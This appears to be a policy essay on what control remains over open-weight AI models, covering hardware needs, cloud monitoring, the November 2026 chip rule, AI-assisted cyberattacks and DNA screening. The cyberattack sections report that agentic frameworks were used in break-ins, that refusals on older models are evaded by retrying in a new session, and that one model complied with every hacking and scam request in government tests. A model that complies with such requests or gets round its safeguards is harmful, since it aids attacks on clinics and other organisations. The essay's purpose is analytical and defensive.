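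If a developer doesn't filter its training data and later finds that its model has learned dangerous information, it has no good way to remove that information. Attackers most easily undo the methods that remove knowledge after training, so the safe choices are to train a new model or keep the weights private.

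## Do hosting, computing power and defence still give some control?

Hosting companies and chip sellers still have some control over the largest open-weight models, but almost none over small ones. A model with trillions of parameters needs hardware that most people have to rent, and the provider can refuse them, while a model with 8 billion parameters runs on a laptop. Defence works whichever model an attacker uses. Attacks with AI tools and cheap open models rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, but nearly all of them exploited weaknesses that the victims could have fixed.

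### The hardware each size of model needs

A computer runs a model quickly only if all the weights fit in fast memory. AI companies use accelerators, processors built for this kind of arithmetic, and a common type has 80 gigabytes of memory. For a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone need:

10¹² × 4 / 8 = 500 gigabytes

500 / 80 = 6.25, so seven accelerators

| Parameters | Size at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte accelerators | Typical machine |
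|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | 1 | A laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 gigabytes | 1 | A desktop with two gaming cards |
| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | 7 | A server with eight accelerators |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1,400 gigabytes | 18 | Three such servers |

An operator needs somewhat more than this, because the computer also has to store the text it is working on. Renting 18 accelerators at $3 an hour each costs $54 an hour. A criminal group could easily afford that, so having to open an account with a company is a bigger obstacle than the price.

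A patient user can manage with less. Ordinary server memory is slower than an accelerator's but much cheaper, and for a single user the top speed is roughly:

tokens per second = memory speed / data read per token

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its parameters to produce each token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A server that reads 460 gigabytes a second from memory could therefore produce about nine tokens a second. That is somewhat faster than most people read and enough for one person asking questions, but an agent would need more than 30 hours to write a million tokens. The server would also need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has.

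The hardware barrier at least applies to the models closest to the frontier. Kimi K3, which is the same size as its successor, K3.1 Pro, displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard within a day of being announced in July, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

### How fast small models catch up

The barrier limits access to a particular ability only until a smaller model has it too. In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. In April 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 69 percent with 3.8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. Between those dates, the number of parameters needed for that score halved about every six months.

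Stanford's AI Index reports a larger reduction in parameters, 142-fold in two years, but it starts from Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion. PaLM was an inefficient model, since Chinchilla was already getting nearly the same score with an eighth as many parameters.

Going from a trillion parameters to 8 billion takes about seven halvings, which would take three and a half years at Chinchilla's rate or two years at the AI Index's rate. The wait is shorter for someone with a good gaming card, which can hold a larger model than a phone. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that models running on one such card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier.

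These figures probably overstate what small models can do, because they come from benchmarks and developers often train on similar questions. A small model can also store fewer facts and tends to do worse on long tasks, so it may equal an older large model on a test and still be less useful to a hacker. Still, small models are clearly improving. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that better algorithms and model designs are making AI available on more kinds of device without extra computing power.

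Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that murderous doctors are rare because the long training that teaches someone to poison people untraceably also instils a moral code. It adds that a model offers the advice without the training, and that AI companies' guardrails will not prevent this in the long term because people will be able to run small open models themselves.

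### What hosts and cloud companies can see

An inference provider, which runs a model and sells its answers, can read each request and refuse it. A cloud company that rents out bare accelerators knows who is paying, how many accelerators they use and how much data they move, but it does not normally look at what they are running. Some newer accelerators can encrypt a customer's work so that the cloud company cannot read it. In practice, the cloud company can refuse a customer but not an individual request.

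Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60 percent of the world's cloud market in 2025, but a user they refuse needs only one other willing provider. Dozens of smaller companies rent out accelerators, and on some marketplaces individuals rent out their own. As with Ethereum's block builders, refusals achieve little until nearly everyone refuses. However, finding another host takes more effort than waiting for the next block, and a large company would not move its customers' data to an unknown host.

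In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train very large models. Such a rule could help detect a laboratory that rents thousands of accelerators for months, but would reveal little about someone who rents eight for an afternoon to run an existing model. Identity checks also show only who opened an account. Criminals can buy access from illegal resellers, and British officials have seen attackers use them.

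Inference providers could detect more misuse if they read what their customers write, but this would seriously reduce customers' privacy. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A filter that catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Staff would have to read roughly 110 harmless private requests for every harmful one they found. The provider could reduce the number of false alarms by looking for patterns across many requests from the same account, but it would then have to keep records of every customer's requests.

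Many companies use open-weight models to keep their data private. If hosts inspected every request, some customers would move to their own hardware, including those with the most reason to hide what they do. Anthropic publishes what it learns about misuse of its models, but Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that the data likely understate the activity of the most capable attackers, who may choose open models to avoid monitoring.

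### The chip rule of November 2026

Chip controls are better at preventing developers from training a new model than at stopping people from running an old one. Suppose a developer trains a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion operations, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵, counting only the 104 billion parameters in use at each step. If each accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 of them would take 54 days. Anyone can then run the finished model on 18 accelerators, which are much easier to hide than 10,000.

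Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. A new rule from BIS, which runs US export controls, closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Because the rule depends on where the customer is based, a data centre in Malaysia cannot avoid it by keeping the chips in Malaysia.

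Data centres abroad must also identify their end users if they serve companies from these countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for buyers with an American parent company if the seller reports the transaction.

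The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from these countries to "train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Data centres and exporters have to investigate both direct and indirect ownership, so a Chinese company should not be able to rent chips simply by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

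The rule does not cover weights, or a criminal in Brazil who runs a small model on a gaming computer. A few accelerators would probably not count as "significant" computing power either. The rule also leaves open other ways to build a strong model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) says Chinese developers have used smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation from American models. Of these, the rule mainly addresses the data centres.

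Chip controls could slow the development of new Chinese models, but they may also give Chinese laboratories another reason to publish the ones they finish. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that China, which cannot accumulate hardware as its main rival does, compensates by publishing its models and letting developers around the world improve them. Work done on American computers can then help a Chinese laboratory that is short of chips.

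### When a released model ages

A laboratory cannot take back a model it has released, but it can keep the next one private. The old weights work as well as before, but they contain nothing about events or software that appeared after training, and newer models surpass them. A web search can supply some of the missing information, but not the greater skill of a newer model.

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) cites an estimate from October 2025 that open models were about three months behind closed ones on average. In December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure. The two methods differ, but the gap seems to have stayed roughly constant, so open models seem to have improved about as fast as closed ones. If every laboratory stopped publishing weights, the gap would grow by a month every month, and after a year it would be about 15 months.

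Beijing could cause much of that change, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cites. The most restrictive option was barring public release. CNAS's October commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes the draft export controls announced that month as a possible shift away from China's support for open models.

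Other observers are less sure that China is closing off access to its open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a speech on 17 July Xi Jinping called for openness but also for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the draft controls as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of models but isn't doing so now. It expects the start-ups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models to suffer most if Beijing does.

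Withholding successors to released models works only if nearly all leading developers do it. If China's laboratories stopped releasing weights, people could move to American models such as Amazon's Ergo, though in early December Ergo was further behind the closed models than the Chinese model Kimi was. They could also keep fine-tuning the last Chinese releases, which would still become outdated, but more slowly.

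A model's age also matters less to criminals than to companies. A company that builds a product on an old model may lose customers to a competitor with a new one. A hacker only needs a model good enough to beat the target's defences, so an old model becomes less useful only as those defences improve. In biology, a model may lose very little of its usefulness to criminals as it ages. If it could help someone make a dangerous virus, it could probably still do so years later, because the human body's defences are not regularly updated the way software's are.

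### Attacks with cheap open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let an AI model plan and carry out a break-in, and were originally designed to test an organisation's own defences. The attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers.

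Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Artex is the framework getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks work faster than a person, search more thoroughly, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run.

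An attack in Argentina shows how little skill an attacker now needs. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described the attack at a conference. The attacker named a healthcare organisation and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it which services to attack or how to investigate them. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection, an old and well-understood flaw that lets an outsider send commands to a website's database.

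Loui said easily accessible models such as DeepSeek's can become powerful hacking tools in the right hands. "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome," he said, and an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session and try again. According to CNAS, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in tests by CAISI, an American government body, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

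This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but weaker evidence that open weights caused the rise. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold accounts. If open models disappeared, some attackers would switch to resold accounts.

The timing suggests that weights alone were not enough. DeepSeek's best-known model came out in January 2025, but the NCSC saw the marked rise only from September 2026. The frameworks spread in between. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) also reported in July that hackers were growing more comfortable with AI in their daily work, and that underground markets were selling altered models and ready-made hacking services. Open models had also become better at hacking by then, so the frameworks do not explain the whole rise.

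### Patching and detection

The NCSC found that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Organisations have known about most of these practices for years and still neglect them, but they can use them to reduce the harm without anybody's permission and without knowing which model an attacker has.

Speed matters more than it used to. Suppose that attackers try to exploit a newly published flaw at random times, d days apart on average. The chance that a system escapes until its owner repairs it after t days is:

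e^(−t/d)

If d is 10, an owner who waits 30 days has a 5 percent chance of escaping, and one who waits a day has a 90 percent chance. If AI tools reduce d to 1, the chance after waiting a day falls to 37 percent, and the owner has to act within four hours to keep it at about 85 percent.

Current frameworks are also easy to detect because they try many attacks in quick succession, though the NCSC warns that this may change if their developers prioritise stealth. For now, an organisation has a good chance of noticing an attack if it monitors its network. Without monitoring, it may not find out until its systems stop working.

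Defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warned of this in September. An attacker can let an agent try things and ignore the damage, while a hospital cannot let one shut down machines on a guess. At the time of the warning, software makers had been issuing security updates at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported a marked rise two months later. It had earlier forecast that, by 2027, AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest updates.

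Defending against AI-assisted hacking may soon become harder. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which has no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install updates within hours. If open-weight models lag these two by the usual three to six months, anyone will be able to download a comparable model by about the spring of 2027.

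Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that also clears away dry brush. Old, neglected systems would disappear, and the rest would be safer. That may be true of the whole internet in the long run, but in the meantime a small clinic with old equipment and no security staff could lose its patients' records.

### Screening DNA orders and stopping payments

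A person who gets instructions for making a biological weapon from a model may still need to order DNA. Many of the companies that make DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and they can refuse a suspicious order without knowing whether the customer used a model.

But the screening has serious gaps. In a test described by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers in 2024, 36 of 38 providers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI-designed versions of toxins could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The update helps only at companies that install it, and a buyer needs just one company that doesn't screen properly. Benchtop machines that make DNA could also let people avoid ordering it.

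Fraud offers a better control point, because the fraudster has to receive the money somewhere. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a bank transfer for up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's companies splitting the cost. The fraudster's bank therefore has a financial reason to close the account, whether a person or a model wrote the messages. The rule does not help victims who pay in cryptocurrency.

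Some harms have no step that an outsider can block. Someone at home can make a fake nude of a classmate without a supplier or payment, and the first person able to intervene may be whoever receives the picture.

### Component rules, shared duties and limits before release

Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight parts, each of which can be more or less open: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), operational control and records, applications, and the people involved. They argue that lawmakers who see AI models as only open or closed end up considering bans, whereas separate rules on liability, competition, intellectual property, trade and government support could deal with each part.

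The November chip rule restricts computing power but not the weights, which shows how this approach can work. But it gives less control when one person controls all the relevant parts. Somebody running a small model on a laptop also has the computing power, writes the system prompt, chooses the application and decides whether to keep records. Separate rules for each part then all apply to the same person, who may be willing to break all of them.

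Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, proposes on his personal site, dri.es, that whoever controls a decision should be responsible for it. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, and sites that distribute weights would have to show where files came from and that nobody has tampered with them. Companies would be responsible for what their products may do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk person who then causes harm.

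Buytaert would let a government block a model's release only if there were clear evidence that publishing it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would.

The second condition would be hard to meet even when several governments together could prevent the harm. If laboratories in two countries are about to publish equally dangerous models, each government can truthfully say that blocking its own would achieve little, and both models are then released. The condition makes sense for a government acting alone, but it should not stop governments from agreeing to act together.

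A third position is that only limits before release are enough, because any control afterwards is partial. The strongest argument for it is that people can run models on laptops, which no hosting or chip rule can control. But testers cannot anticipate everything before release, because they would have to guess what tools people will build over the next two years. If better frameworks made old DeepSeek models more useful to hackers, a test of the bare model in January 2025 would have underestimated the danger.

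Limits on release also do not cover models that nobody intends to publish. Anthropic suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. A release test would never be applied to such a model, but a shortage of chips might prevent or delay it. Özcan and colleagues would let a model's openness depend on a rigorous assessment of its risks, but they also call for investment in society's preparedness.

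R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that when one company restricts access to a dangerous capability, it may control only who can use it easily, since others can get the same result by other means. That fairly describes most of the controls discussed here, but making misuse harder still deters people who would act on impulse, and it can give software makers a few months to fix flaws before a comparable open model appears.

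The value of a delay depends on the harm. A few months can be enough to fix a known flaw in a web server, so limiting release and good defence support each other. The same delay would do little to prepare hospitals for an engineered virus, and a single failure of DNA screening could cause an epidemic. The case for keeping weights private is therefore much stronger for a model with dangerous skill in biology than for one that finds old flaws in neglected websites.
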